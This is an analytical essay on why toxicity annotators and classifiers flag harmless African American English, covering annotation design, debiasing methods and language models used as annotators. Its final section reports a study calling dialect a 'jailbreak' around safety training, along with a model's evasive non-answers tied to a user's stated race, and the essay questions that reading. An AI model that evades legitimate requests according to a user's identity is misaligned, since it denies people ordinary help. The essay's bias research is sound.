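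A particularly serious weakness of Duncker's approach here is that people's values can affect what they take an act to mean. In a 1985 study, Ragsdale asked people to rank values such as equality and explain how they understood each one. Those who ranked a value highly tended to understand it differently from those who ranked it low. That fits Duncker's view, but it doesn't show whether the interpretation determined the ranking or the ranking influenced the interpretation.

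Ragsdale also describes how prejudice can give people a fixed way of interpreting everything that members of a group do. An annotator who expects hostility from Black users may sincerely read a friendly tweet as a threat. A comprehension test would count this error as missing knowledge, even though prejudice caused it. Explaining the tweet might correct that label but leave the annotator just as likely to misread the next one.

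### Words that describe and evaluate at once

It is harder to tell whether annotators lacked knowledge or held different values because the labels themselves both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call concepts that do this, such as cruelty and courage, "thick concepts", a term Bernard Williams popularized in 1985. Calling someone cruel describes how they treat others and also condemns it. "Wrong" is a thin concept because it condemns an act without describing it.

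"Rude", "disrespectful" and "derogatory" are thick terms, meaning that they both describe and evaluate. Dixon's raters used a definition of toxicity that combined in a single label a description, an evaluation and a prediction that someone would leave the discussion, and nobody can recover the three parts from that label.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can learn the descriptive part of a thick concept alone. John McDowell argued that people can't apply such a concept to new cases unless they understand why it matters to those who use it. On this view, an annotator has to understand AAE speakers' outlook, though not necessarily share it, to learn what they consider disrespectful, and a list of harmless words isn't enough. Simon Blackburn and other critics think that the description and the attitude can be separated. If so, an annotator could learn to pick out the same tweets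 as AAE speakers do but feel differently about them.

The word "understand" can make a judgement look like a fact. *Annotators with Attitudes* recommends recruiting AAE speakers, or people who "understand" that AAE and its typical words are not inherently toxic. It is a fact about English that "his ass" means "him", but whether the word is toxic is a judgement. A developer who selects annotators because they agree it isn't toxic has already decided how some of the labels should come out.

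Annotators may also mean different things by the label. If one uses "offensive" for any profanity and another only for contempt, they can agree about the words, the speaker and everyone's reactions and still label a tweet differently. Neither is ignorant of AAE, and they may even share the same values, but they may still disagree about how a moderation system should use the word.

### Deferring to a community's convention

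An annotator who learns that AAE speakers consider a word harmless must also accept that the speakers' own convention should decide the label before labelling the word harmless. This is a value judgement, and people don't apply it to every community. If the members of an internet forum considered antisemitic jokes harmless among themselves, an annotator who learned this would have no reason to change the label on the jokes.

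A defender of the knowledge explanation can reply that the AAE convention affects what the words mean. A speaker who says "I saw his ass yesterday" expresses no contempt, so an annotator who objects to contempt can label the sentence harmless without deferring to anyone. The forum's convention only makes contempt acceptable among members, without changing what the jokes mean.

This reply works well for "his ass" but less well for the in-group n-word. Even if the "-a" form is a separate word, as Jones and Hall argue, linguists can't settle by studying its meaning whether it's acceptable to use a word with that history in public, where strangers will read it. Knowing the meaning also isn't always enough to judge a particular post. One person Chance and colleagues interviewed about the n-word pointed out that in-group use can still put someone down in another way, such as over class.

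Annotators who still call a tweet offensive after reading about the convention may be rejecting the extra premise, but they may also have doubted the information or not seen how it applied to the tweet. The ratings that remained high in the priming experiment could therefore reflect different values but aren't strong evidence of them, particularly since the workers were never told some of the relevant facts.

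### What insiders know

Standpoint epistemology is a family of theories about how social position affects knowledge. Sandra Harding, Patricia Hill Collins and others argue that members of oppressed groups are often better placed than others to understand how their society works, because they have to deal with parts of it that others can ignore. Most of these philosophers think that belonging to a group isn't enough to give someone this understanding, and that people have to work it out, often together, by reflecting on what has happened to them.

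A modest version of the theory is only about factual knowledge. Someone who has heard many racist insinuations will recognise a new one sooner and know more about the harm it does. This supports hiring insiders as annotators, though the Chicago study is a reason to choose them for local experience as well as identity.

A stronger version also covers values, holding that people who have suffered contempt can tell whether something is wrong or harmless when others can't. An outsider who understood every word of an AAE tweet and still called it toxic would then lack a kind of knowledge, the insight in the last row of the table. That may be true, but any difference in values would then count as ignorance, which makes the knowledge explanation almost impossible to test. To compare the two explanations fairly, researchers have to count only the facts in the first four rows as "missing knowledge".

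Disagreement among community members is a problem for any simple version of the theory that annotators' unfamiliarity explains the false positives. If each post were either hateful or harmless, and community members could tell which, they should mostly agree. In the study by Chance and colleagues, they agreed only slightly more than would be expected at random.

But much of insiders' disagreement could come from facts that a short post leaves out, rather than from different values. Chance and colleagues' annotators often couldn't settle from the text whom a slur was aimed at, which is a matter of fact. Agreement on the target was 0.16 for the f-word, 0.24 for the b-word and 0.19 for the n-word, no higher than agreement on whether the post was derogatory. These figures don't really support Chance and colleagues' statement that annotators agreed relatively well on seemingly objective features,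 such as the target, and much less on questions that called for interpretation. The comparison is rough, because annotators chose between six kinds of target but only "yes" or "no" for derogatory use.

Some of the disagreement is clearly about values. One person interviewed about the f-word wondered whether sparing one reader harm by removing a post would justify the harm to people who use the word for their own reasons. Two people who knew exactly how a post would affect everyone could still disagree about whether to remove it, because they would have to decide whose harm matters more.

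### What makes a label a mistake

Whether an annotator has made a mistake also depends on what the developer asked for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, the developer asks annotators for their own views and treats the labels much like survey responses. In prescriptive annotation, the developer asks annotators to apply one written standard, even if they disagree with it.

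The same "toxic" label on "I saw his ass yesterday" can be right or wrong depending on the task:

| Why the annotator chose "toxic" | Asked for their own view | Asked to apply a rule against insults | Asked to apply a rule against all profanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| They took it as a remark about a man's body | Sincere, but a misreading | Wrong | Right by luck |
| They understood it but dislike the word "ass" | Right | Wrong | Right |
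| They understood it but dislike AAE | Right | Wrong | Right by luck |

A label can accurately report an annotator's view and still be a bad basis for moderation. An annotator who dislikes AAE and says so has answered a descriptive question accurately, but a developer who trains a classifier on that answer will build the prejudice into it. Under a prescriptive approach, annotators can apply a rule correctly even though the rule itself is unfair to AAE speakers.

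To test how much the instructions matter, Röttger and colleagues ran an experiment with 200 tweets from the 2017 Davidson collection. They chose only tweets on which the original crowd workers had disagreed. Most workers had labelled 100 of these tweets hateful, and most had not for the other 100. The researchers randomly divided 60 annotators in the United Kingdom into three groups of 20, and every group labelled all 200 tweets.

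| What annotators received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators given detailed guidelines agreed with each other far more. Those given a short definition agreed no more than those asked for their personal opinions, and disagreements within both groups tended to be about the same tweets. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance fall back on their own views. They measured agreement, not correctness, so the experiment doesn't show that the guidelines led to better labels, since annotators following a badly written rule could all make the same mistake.

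A label that changes when annotators receive information did not necessarily come from ignorance. The annotators with detailed guidelines learned which standard to apply, but received no facts about the authors or about how particular communities use words, and they still labelled differently from the other groups. Workers in the priming experiment read that certain words were harmless, and they too may have taken this as a standard to apply.

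The original labels are harder to call wrong if annotators were giving their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive annotation, which invites such opinions, from prescriptive annotation, which asks annotators to apply a set rule. They judge that the 2017 Davidson collection follows neither approach clearly, because its workers received a brief definition with subjective elements such as the perceived intent of a tweet's author. They consider the Founta collection moderately prescriptive, since its workers had detailed definitions but no comprehensive guidelines. If annotators with a brief definition mostly apply their own standards, many of the Davidson labels are probably personal opinions that later researchers have treated as attempts to apply a rule.

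Röttger and colleagues classify the priming experiment as strongly descriptive, a label for tasks that ask annotators for their own opinions. The label fits the question about whether a tweet offended the worker, but not the one about whether the tweet could offend anyone. Röttger's own descriptive instructions told annotators to ignore what other people might find hateful. The clearest result of the priming experiment therefore comes from the question about offending anyone, where workers were not asked to give their own views or to apply a rule.

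Röttger and colleagues also cite Sap's two papers as evidence from descriptive annotation that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate AAE as toxic. The priming paper does not compare their ratings with those of Black annotators, and *Annotators with Attitudes* found no significant difference between Black and White annotators.

Prescriptive annotation still requires knowledge of AAE. Röttger and colleagues point out that the people who write guidelines have to know the subject and the texts. If they don't know that "his ass" can mean "him", the guidelines probably won't cover it, and annotators will have to rely on their own reading. Detailed guidelines can therefore produce consistent labels but the same false positives as before, because the people who wrote them didn't know the dialect.

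### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Some observations would favour one explanation much more than the other.

| What researchers ask annotators to do | Result that favours missing knowledge | Result that favours different values |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase a tweet before labelling it | Those who mark it as toxic get the meaning wrong | They get the meaning right |
| Learn what "his ass" means, then rate new tweets with "her ass" and "my ass" | Ratings of the new tweets fall as well | Ratings of the new tweets stay high |
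| Read an explanation and reconsider their first label | They say that they misread the tweet | They stand by the label, or change it only out of deference |
| Predict how AAE speakers would rate a tweet | They expect AAE speakers to object | They know that AAE speakers wouldn't object, but object themselves |

Researchers could tell whether annotators object to swearing or dislike AAE by having them also rate White-aligned tweets with the same swear words, which the experiment with glosses also needs. Annotators who object to swearing should rate tweets in both dialects as about equally toxic, while those who dislike AAE should rate the AAE tweets as more toxic. Misreading would also raise the ratings of only the AAE tweets, so researchers would have to combine this comparison with the glosses to distinguish misreading from dislike.

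The predictions are especially useful because researchers can check them against real ratings by AAE speakers. The gap between an outsider's rating and the speakers' rating then splits into two parts:

$$\text{own} - \text{actual} = (\text{own} - \text{predicted}) + (\text{predicted} - \text{actual})$$

Suppose AAE speakers give a tweet an average rating of 0.10, while outsiders predict that average to be 0.35 and rate the tweet 0.50 themselves. Of the total gap of 0.40, 0.25 comes from the outsiders not knowing how AAE speakers react. The remaining 0.15 is the difference between the outsiders' own rating and the one they expect from AAE speakers. Researchers can't get these figures from the priming experiment's question about "anyone", because it doesn't name a group whose reactions they could measure.

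The split isn't perfect, because annotators who are offended may assume that everyone else would be too. Researchers could reduce this by paying a bonus for accurate predictions, which would give annotators a reason to set their own feelings aside. Researchers would also need the paraphrases, since an annotator might correctly predict that AAE speakers see nothing wrong with a tweet and still be offended by something it doesn't say.

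## Correcting the labels and the models

A developer whose classifier flags too much harmless AAE can change the model, the labels, or the way annotators produce the labels. The right choice depends on the cause. If the classifier treats the dialect itself as a sign of abuse, training it differently may be enough. If annotators marked harmless tweets as toxic, a classifier that reproduces their labels perfectly will still flag harmless tweets. A skewed training sample needs more harmless text, which Dixon and colleagues added for identity terms.

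The best-known methods for reducing dialect bias date from 2020 and 2021. Researchers tested them mainly on the Davidson and Founta tweet datasets with models that are now old, so the reported error rates don't describe current systems. Their failures are more useful, because a newer model trained on the same kind of labels can fail in the same ways.

### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to stop a classifier from using dialect as a proxy for toxicity. In their system, an encoder *H* turns a tweet *x* into a list of numbers. A classifier *C* uses those numbers to predict whether the tweet is toxic, and an adversary *D* uses them to predict whether it is in AAE.

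The researchers first trained the encoder and classifier in the ordinary way. They then alternated between two kinds of training. The adversary learned to recover the dialect from the encoder's numbers, and the encoder and classifier learned to minimise

$$\alpha\,L\big(C(H(x)),\,y\big) + (1-\alpha)\,L\big(D(H(x)),\,0.5\big)$$

Here *L* measures the size of an error and *y* is the annotators' label. The left-hand term is small when the classifier reproduces that label. The right-hand term is small when the adversary gives every tweet a 50% chance of being AAE, which means it can no longer detect the dialect. Xia and colleagues set *α* to 0.05, so nearly all the weight was on hiding the dialect.

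The table shows how often the system classified harmless AAE tweets as offensive or abusive. Tweets counted as harmless if annotators had not labelled them as toxic. The researchers assumed that Blodgett's tweets were harmless.

| Training data | Test tweets | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | AAE tweets from the Founta collection | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta | Blodgett's AAE tweets | 16.4% | 14.3% |
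| Davidson | AAE tweets from the Davidson collection | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson | Blodgett's AAE tweets | 23.7% | 24.3% |

With the Founta data, the method removed about one in seven false positives and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. With the Davidson data, it didn't help. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the test set. Annotators had labelled 97% of its AAE tweets as toxic, so only 49 could be false positives, and the rise in the false positive rate from 38.3% to 42.6% amounts to about two tweets. But the method also failed on a sample of 20,000 of Blodgett's tweets. A more likely reason is that the Davidson data contains too little harmless AAE for any classifier to learn from.

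The adversary's accuracy fell by only 2 to 10 percentage points, so the encoder's output still contained information about dialect. When the researchers continued training, the classifier also got much worse at detecting abuse.

A more basic limitation is that *y* is still the annotators' label. If they consistently marked "his ass" as toxic, the left-hand term trains the classifier to do the same, in any dialect. Hiding the dialect from the classifier is also the opposite of priming, which draws annotators' attention to the dialect.

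### Giving the classifier more AAE

Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, assumed instead that an ordinary classifier has seen too little AAE to judge it well. They combined two classifiers:

1. A general classifier judges every tweet. If it finds a tweet harmless, that decision stands.
2. If it finds the tweet toxic, Blodgett's dialect estimator checks whether the tweet is probably in AAE, with a threshold of 60%.
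3. If so, a specialised classifier makes the final decision.

The researchers first trained the specialised classifier to predict missing words in a large set of unlabelled AAE tweets, then to predict toxicity labels for AAE tweets. It receives only tweets that the general classifier has flagged, so it can remove a flag but never add one.

On the Founta data, the false positive rate for AAE fell from 22.9% to 18.3%. But only 17 of the 117 AAE test tweets were labeled harmless, so the average number of false positives fell from about four to about three. On four Twitter collections combined, the rate fell from 30.0% to 27.7%. AAE tweets in that combined set were still 2.8 times as likely as standard English tweets to be predicted toxic, almost the same ratio as before.

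The specialised classifier was trained on more AAE, but the toxicity labels in its training data came from the same annotators, who had marked 84% of the AAE tweets in the Founta data as toxic. It still flagged "Yea all these bad ass bey bey kids ride bikes over here".

Later researchers have also tried adding information about dialect. *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness* (2024) trained one model both to recognise AAE and to judge features such as offensiveness and intent. Adding the dialect task improved most results, but these measured agreement with existing labels. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that dialect-aware fine-tuning (extra training on suitable text) made a language model fairer on text with many AAE features without causing major errors elsewhere. However, that study was about recognising emotions, and the fine-tuned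 model still missed joy in AAE at several times the rate for general American English.

The training data may matter more than the choice of debiasing method. Iftimie and Zinn (2020) found in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* that the success of simple methods depended heavily on how researchers had built the training set.

### Equal error rates with the wrong labels

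A developer can make a model's false positive rates for AAE and White-aligned English equal and still leave the annotators' errors in place, as in the earlier invented example of 100 harmless AAE tweets.

Suppose that a classifier is tested on 100 harmless tweets in African American English and 100 harmless White-aligned tweets. Annotators mislabelled 40 of the African American English tweets, which contain phrases like "his ass", and labelled all the White-aligned tweets correctly. The classifier flags the 40 mislabelled tweets, 15 of the other 60 in African American English, and 10 of the White-aligned tweets. The developer then adjusts the model until it flags both groups at the same rate.

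| | AAE tweets flagged | AAE rate by the annotators' labels | AAE rate by the speakers' judgement | White-aligned rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 + 15 | 15/60 = 25% | 55/100 = 55% | 10% |
| After | 40 + 6 | 6/60 = 10% | 46/100 = 46% | 10% |

The gap disappears when measured against the annotators' labels, but the classifier still flags harmless AAE tweets at more than four times the rate for harmless White-aligned tweets. If the developer changed the classifier so that it stopped flagging the 40 mislabelled tweets, the test would count them as 40 cases of missed abuse.

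This happens because the annotators all made the same kind of mistake about the same kind of phrase. If they had mislabelled 40 tweets at random, out of carelessness, the other 60 would be a fair sample of all 100, and the true rate after the adjustment would also be about 10%.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves a result for training data in which random errors have given some members of one group the unfavourable label. Under certain conditions, a developer can still find the best classifier by requiring that people with the favourable label get a favourable prediction equally often in both groups. In toxicity detection the favourable label is "harmless", so this means requiring equal false positive rates. Requiring equal false negative rates as well doesn't work. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) reports a similar asymmetry. But errors due to unfamiliarity with a dialect would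 cluster on particular words and constructions, so a developer can't rely on these results for AAE.

Some fairness requirements can do harm when the labels are wrong. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives an invented example in which 70% of one group's negative examples are mislabelled as positive. Requiring the classifier to detect the same share of labelled positives in both groups cuts its accuracy for the other group, whose labels are all correct, from 100% to 50%. Wang and colleagues propose estimating how often labels are wrong in each group and correcting for it during training. A developer could estimate the error rate for AAE by having speakers relabel a sample of tweets. But the correction again treats the errors within each group as random.

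### Relabelling the tweets

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used the Founta collection to compare repairs to the model with a repair to the labels. The label repair assumed that an AAE tweet and its translation into White-aligned English should have the same label, so if the translation of a tweet labelled toxic looked harmless, the original label was probably a mistake.

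Zhou and colleagues had no translation system for AAE, so they gave the language model GPT-3 four example translations, including "I saw his ass yesterday" to "I saw him yesterday", and had it translate the AAE tweets in the training set. They then used classifiers trained on the existing labels to check the translations of tweets that annotators had marked as toxic. When a translation was classified as harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%.

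They compared this with several other methods. In one, they trained the main model alongside a simple helper model that predicted toxicity from the dialect score alone, which encouraged the main model to rely on other features. In another, they kept only the third of the training tweets that were hardest for a model to learn, hoping to discard tweets that it could classify by shortcuts. They also trained on a random third as a control.

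| Training | False positive rate for AAE | White authors' tweets flagged | African American authors' tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 1.74 |
| Helper model | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 1.67 |
| Random third | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% | 1.60 |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 1.84 |
| Relabelled | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 1.53 |

Relabelling worked best for both dialect and race. Training on the hardest third of the data did almost as well on dialect, but it slightly increased the ratio between African American and White authors.

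The differences by race call for some caution. Using a random third of the data lowered the ratio to 1.60, although this wasn't meant to correct anything. The researchers also used only 12,000 of the survey respondents' tweets. If African Americans' share of these tweets matched their share of the respondents, they wrote about 1,100, and the drop from 12.6% to 10.6% amounts to about 22 tweets.

Zhou and colleagues called relabelling a proof of concept and strongly cautioned against using it in practice. GPT-3's training data probably included few varieties of AAE. Language models can also produce toxic text, so the translations could be more toxic than the originals. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and on average agreed with 84% of them. At that rate, about 150 of the 954 new labels would be wrong.

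Translation can also hide an insult. If GPT-3 had translated "Get your triflin' ass out of here" as "Please leave", the sentence would have looked harmless only because the translation was poor. The classifiers that scored the translations were also trained on the annotators' labels. They labeled the translation "oh fuck take a day off man" toxic, so the original tweet kept its toxic label. The method can correct some misunderstandings of dialect, but it keeps the annotators' standards for swearing.

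AAE speakers could relabel the tweets instead, and Zhou and colleagues recommend recruiting them or other experts. In their study of reclaimed slurs, Chance and colleagues paid 21 community members $45 each to label 100 posts, or $3.15 per post for an average of seven opinions. At that price, relabelling the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets would cost roughly $26,000. Recruiting enough annotators may be harder than paying them, since Chance and colleagues hoped for 15 per slur but got between six and nine.

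### Changing how annotators work

A developer collecting new labels can try to prevent the errors, most cheaply by explaining the dialect in the instructions. This assumes that annotators make the errors because they don't know the dialect. AAE speakers could review a sample of the tweets, pick out phrases that outsiders might misread, and write a short note on each. Annotators would then see the note beside any tweet with that phrase.

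The priming experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because its instructions also identified which words were harmless. A note about the speaker could also trigger the prejudices that *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* warns about, so a note about the phrase is safer.

Matching raters to the text also assumes that other raters lack knowledge, but knowledge that is hard to convey in a note. The best recent test, *ModelCitizens* (2025), collected 40,000 ratings of posts about eight groups, with half the ratings coming from members of the group that a post was about. In-group and out-group raters disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, and out-group raters called posts toxic more often. The researchers then trained the same language model on different sets of labels and tested each version against in-group labels.

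| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Out-group | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups | 74.9% |
| In-group | 75.2% |

A model trained on in-group labels scored 2.9 points higher than one trained on out-group labels, a difference of about 19 of the 669 test posts. It beat a model trained on the majority label from both groups by about two posts, which could easily be chance. The test also favours in-group labels because it treats in-group raters' judgments as correct. The posts are machine-written statements that mention a group, so these gains are weak evidence about AAE. For AAE, a developer should choose raters by testing their comprehension of the dialect rather than by race.

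Some tweets remain ambiguous even to annotators who know the dialect well, because whether they are toxic depends on who is speaking and to whom. Showing annotators the author or the thread can settle such cases. For *ModelCitizens*, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a comment before and after each post. The added comments made some posts look harmless and others toxic. They reduced disagreement between in-group and out-group raters on posts about Black and Asian people but increased it on posts about the other six groups.

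The classifier needs the context too. Suppose a greeting containing the in-group n-word appears 100 times, 70 times between friends and 30 times as an attack, and annotators who see the threads label all 100 correctly. A classifier that receives only the text will learn to give every copy a score of about 30%, so it must flag either all 100 or none.

Giving a classifier the thread is fairly simple, although classifiers don't always use it well. OpenAI's o4-mini was correct for 69.7% of the whole *ModelCitizens* test set but only 65.2% of the posts with added comments. The model trained on in-group labels was correct for 74.5% of those posts. It is much harder to defend giving a classifier the author's race, because the platform would have to ask users for it or guess, and abusive users could lie.

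A developer can also keep every annotator's label instead of a majority vote. The classifier then learns to predict the share of people who would object, or how particular groups of annotators would respond. This helps if some annotators read the tweet correctly and others outvoted them. But if only one in eight annotators knows a construction, the chance that none of five does is

$$(7/8)^5 \approx 51\%$$

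so for about half of the tweets there would be no informed label to keep. Someone also still has to decide whose objections should lead to a flag. That is a choice about values, and a more detailed dataset won't make it for the developer.

### Missed abuse

A repair that makes a classifier flag fewer AAE tweets can also leave AAE speakers less protected from abuse. When Halevy and colleagues trained their ensemble to detect only hate speech, the false positive rate for AAE fell from 3.5% to 0.8%, but the share of hateful AAE tweets that it missed rose from 52% to 80%. Suppose 300 of 10,000 AAE tweets are hateful, which is probably an overestimate. The ensemble would then flag about 260 fewer harmless tweets and miss about 80 more hateful ones.

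These figures rely on the same doubtful labels, so some of the "missed" tweets may have been harmless. Halevy and colleagues therefore treat a higher miss rate for AAE as a possible sign of success. They also read the tweets that the ensemble got wrong in one run. Of the ten that were labeled toxic but predicted harmless, they judged five harmless, two unclear and three toxic.

Two of those three were attacks on Black people. The general classifier had correctly flagged both, but the dialect estimator classified them as AAE, and the specialised classifier did not flag them. One of them seems to be a mocking imitation of AAE. The estimator can't distinguish real dialect from ridicule of it, so racists could avoid such a filter by copying the spelling of the people they are attacking. A threshold of 80% for AAE would have prevented these two errors but would also have sent fewer real AAE tweets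 to the specialised classifier.

A classifier can also have a low false positive rate because it flags too little. Halevy and colleagues tested MinDiff, a method that penalises a model when its scores differ between dialects. On the Founta data, it cut the false positive rate for AAE to 8%, compared with 18% for their own ensemble. But it missed 53% of toxic AAE tweets on average, and the results varied so much between training runs that some models must have flagged almost nothing.

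Correcting for swear words also made a model less accurate overall. When Zhou and colleagues discouraged the model from relying on swear words, its false positive rate on tweets containing them fell from 65% to 44%, but its overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%.

### How to judge whether a remedy worked

1. **Use new labels for the test.** AAE speakers should label the test tweets without seeing the old labels. Otherwise, the test rewards a classifier for repeating the annotators' mistakes.
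2. **Count the harmless AAE tweets.** With 17 of them, a false positive rate of 20% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With 1,000, it is about 1.3 points.
3. **Measure missed abuse at the same threshold.** Report it separately for abuse written in AAE and for abuse aimed at Black people, including imitations of the dialect.
4. **Compare the remedy with something trivial.** Raising the threshold also reduces false positives. A remedy should spare more harmless tweets than a higher threshold does for the same amount of missed abuse.
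5. **Train the model several times.** A difference smaller than the usual variation between runs isn't evidence of anything.
6. **Test it on tweets from another source.** Training on the hardest third of the Founta data reduced false positives on AAE tweets from that collection but did not narrow the gap between Black and White authors elsewhere.
7. **Read the tweets whose prediction changed.** Have AAE speakers sort them into corrected errors and new ones. If most of the cleared tweets contain only mild slang while "I saw his ass yesterday" still gets a flag, the annotators' misreading is probably still in the labels.

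## Using language models as annotators

Developers now use language models for much of the labelling that crowd workers used to do. They describe the category in a prompt, add the text and record the model's answer. The model needs no labelled examples for the task, so it could in principle avoid the errors that toxicity classifiers learn from crowd workers' labels. It has also learned from a huge amount of text, including some AAE. It is therefore useful to know whether the model still rates AAE as more toxic, and whether telling it about the dialect or the author helps.

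### A matched-guise test for text

In the matched-guise studies described earlier, listeners judged one speaker who had recorded the same passage in two dialects. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the method to language models. (*Nature* published a later version as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.) They took 2,019 AAE tweets with translations into standard American English and put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says '...' tends to be". They then recorded the probability the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. For an adjective *x*, the comparison is

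$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{AAE version})}{p(x \mid \text{standard version})}$$

A ratio above 1 means the model associates the adjective more with AAE. The prompt never mentions race and the two versions have the same meaning, so the dialect must cause the difference.

The team tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. For all five models, "rude" was among the five adjectives most strongly associated with AAE speakers. This is a concern for toxicity labelling because definitions of toxicity usually mention rudeness, although calling a speaker rude isn't the same as calling a sentence toxic. A single feature, such as habitual "be" or "ain't", was enough to produce negative associations, and texts with more of these features produced stronger ones.

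When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, GPT-4's top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Training on human feedback, which OpenAI used for GPT-3.5 but not for its predecessor GPT-3, may explain the contrast. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For AAE speakers, it did not change significantly (−1.15 to −1.03).

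### Nineteen models and twenty pairs of messages

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) used matched texts to test 19 models from nine organisations as annotators. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

He began with 15 short self-introductions and 20 confrontational or frustrated messages, all in standard English. He then made an AAE version of each by applying nine features wherever the grammar allowed, including habitual "be", "ain't", multiple negation, "gon'" for the future, and dropping "is" or "are". Each prompt contained ten texts drawn at random from both dialects, without dialect labels. The model answered one yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether it was toxic. He asked about toxicity and anger only for the 20 messages, and about 14 other qualities only for the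 introductions.

The gap in the table is the share of "yes" answers for AAE minus the share for standard English.

| Question | Mean gap | Models with a gap in this direction | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.774 | 19 | 19 |
| Educated speaker | −0.688 | 19 | 19 |
| Hireable | −0.305 | 19 | 14 |
| Intelligent | −0.179 | 16 | 11 |
| Self-disciplined | −0.148 | 16 | 9 |
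| Angry | +0.153 | 19 | 9 |
| Toxic | +0.091 | 18 | Not reported |

On average, the models called the AAE messages toxic about nine percentage points more often than the same messages in standard English. Törnberg doesn't say how many of the 19 toxicity gaps were significant, but he reports 121 significant results across all 16 questions. The six other questions in the table account for 81 of these, which leaves 40 for toxicity and the remaining nine questions, an average of four models per question. The number for toxicity could be higher or lower. The "18 of 19" figure counts gaps in the same direction, whether or not they were significant.

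With only 20 pairs, a gap of this size is hard to establish for any one model. If the gap varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.25, which is a guess, its standard error would be

$$\frac{0.25}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.056$$

and 0.091 would be less than twice that. Agreement among the models helps less than it seems to, because all 19 rated the same messages. If a few of the rewritten messages happened to sound harsher than the originals, nearly every model would have shown a gap.

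Still, the experiment makes a comparison that the research on tweets lacked. Harris and colleagues had recommended rewriting the same text in different grammar to see whether its label changed. Törnberg's nine features don't include swear words, reclaimed slurs or "his ass", so the gap suggests that grammar and pronunciation spellings alone can raise a toxicity rating.

The much larger gap for professional tone is weaker evidence of error. Törnberg argues that nothing in linguistics justifies the gap. But whether a tone is "professional" depends partly on what employers expect, and a model could reflect those expectations accurately even if they are unfair. The gap is also weak evidence about false positives, because a text can be unprofessional without being abusive.

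The toxicity gap isn't a false positive rate either, because the messages were confrontational to begin with and no AAE speakers judged which of them were harmless. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, the emotion recognition study from the previous section, had African Americans fluent in AAE label the tweets with the most AAE features. It found that models based on GPT and BERT wrongly detected anger in AAE more than twice as often as in general American English. Anger isn't toxicity, but this result makes it less likely that Törnberg's anger gap comes only from his choice of messages.

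Text converted to AAE by rule may also differ from real AAE. According to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), tests with artificial AAE tend to underestimate the effects of the real dialect. In that study, the sentiment label changed with the dialect for 15% to 53% of matched pairs. Five of the six models also preferred a standard English continuation even after a sentence in AAE.

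For a developer, the agreement among models matters as much as the size of the gap. If 18 models err in the same direction, replacing one with another or taking a majority vote probably won't remove the error. But all 19 models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones could behave differently.

### Telling a model who wrote the text

Like the crowd workers in the priming experiment, models respond differently when told directly what group someone belongs to, but the results vary by task.

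In a second experiment, Törnberg signalled race through first names in otherwise identical standard English introductions. All 19 models were slightly more likely to call people hireable if they had typically Black names rather than typically White ones, with a mean gap of +0.031. For AAE, the gap was −0.305. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to avoid hiring discrimination that auditors can easily spot, and perhaps overcorrected. He did not ask the models about toxicity in the experiment with names.

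Haq and Saldías (2026) compared dialect with stated identity more directly in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They had two models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, complete 2,219 sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In one condition, the user wrote "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive" before asking for help in standard English. In another, the user gave no biography but asked in AAE, beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". The researchers measured refusals, similarity to the original Wikipedia text, and how negatively the answer portrayed people.

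Stating a Black identity raised Gemma's refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points compared with stating a White identity, while Qwen never refused. Nearly all of these "refusals" were evasions such as asking for the full prompt. Gemma evaded the request 630 times for the user who said he was Black, 116 times for the user who wrote in AAE, and 95 times for a user who wrote in standard English without a biography. The biography therefore probably raised the number of evasions. Haq and Saldías instead conclude that dialect works as a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safety training, because refusals were rare when the user wrote in AAE. But Gemma evaded the AAE request slightly more often than the plain one.

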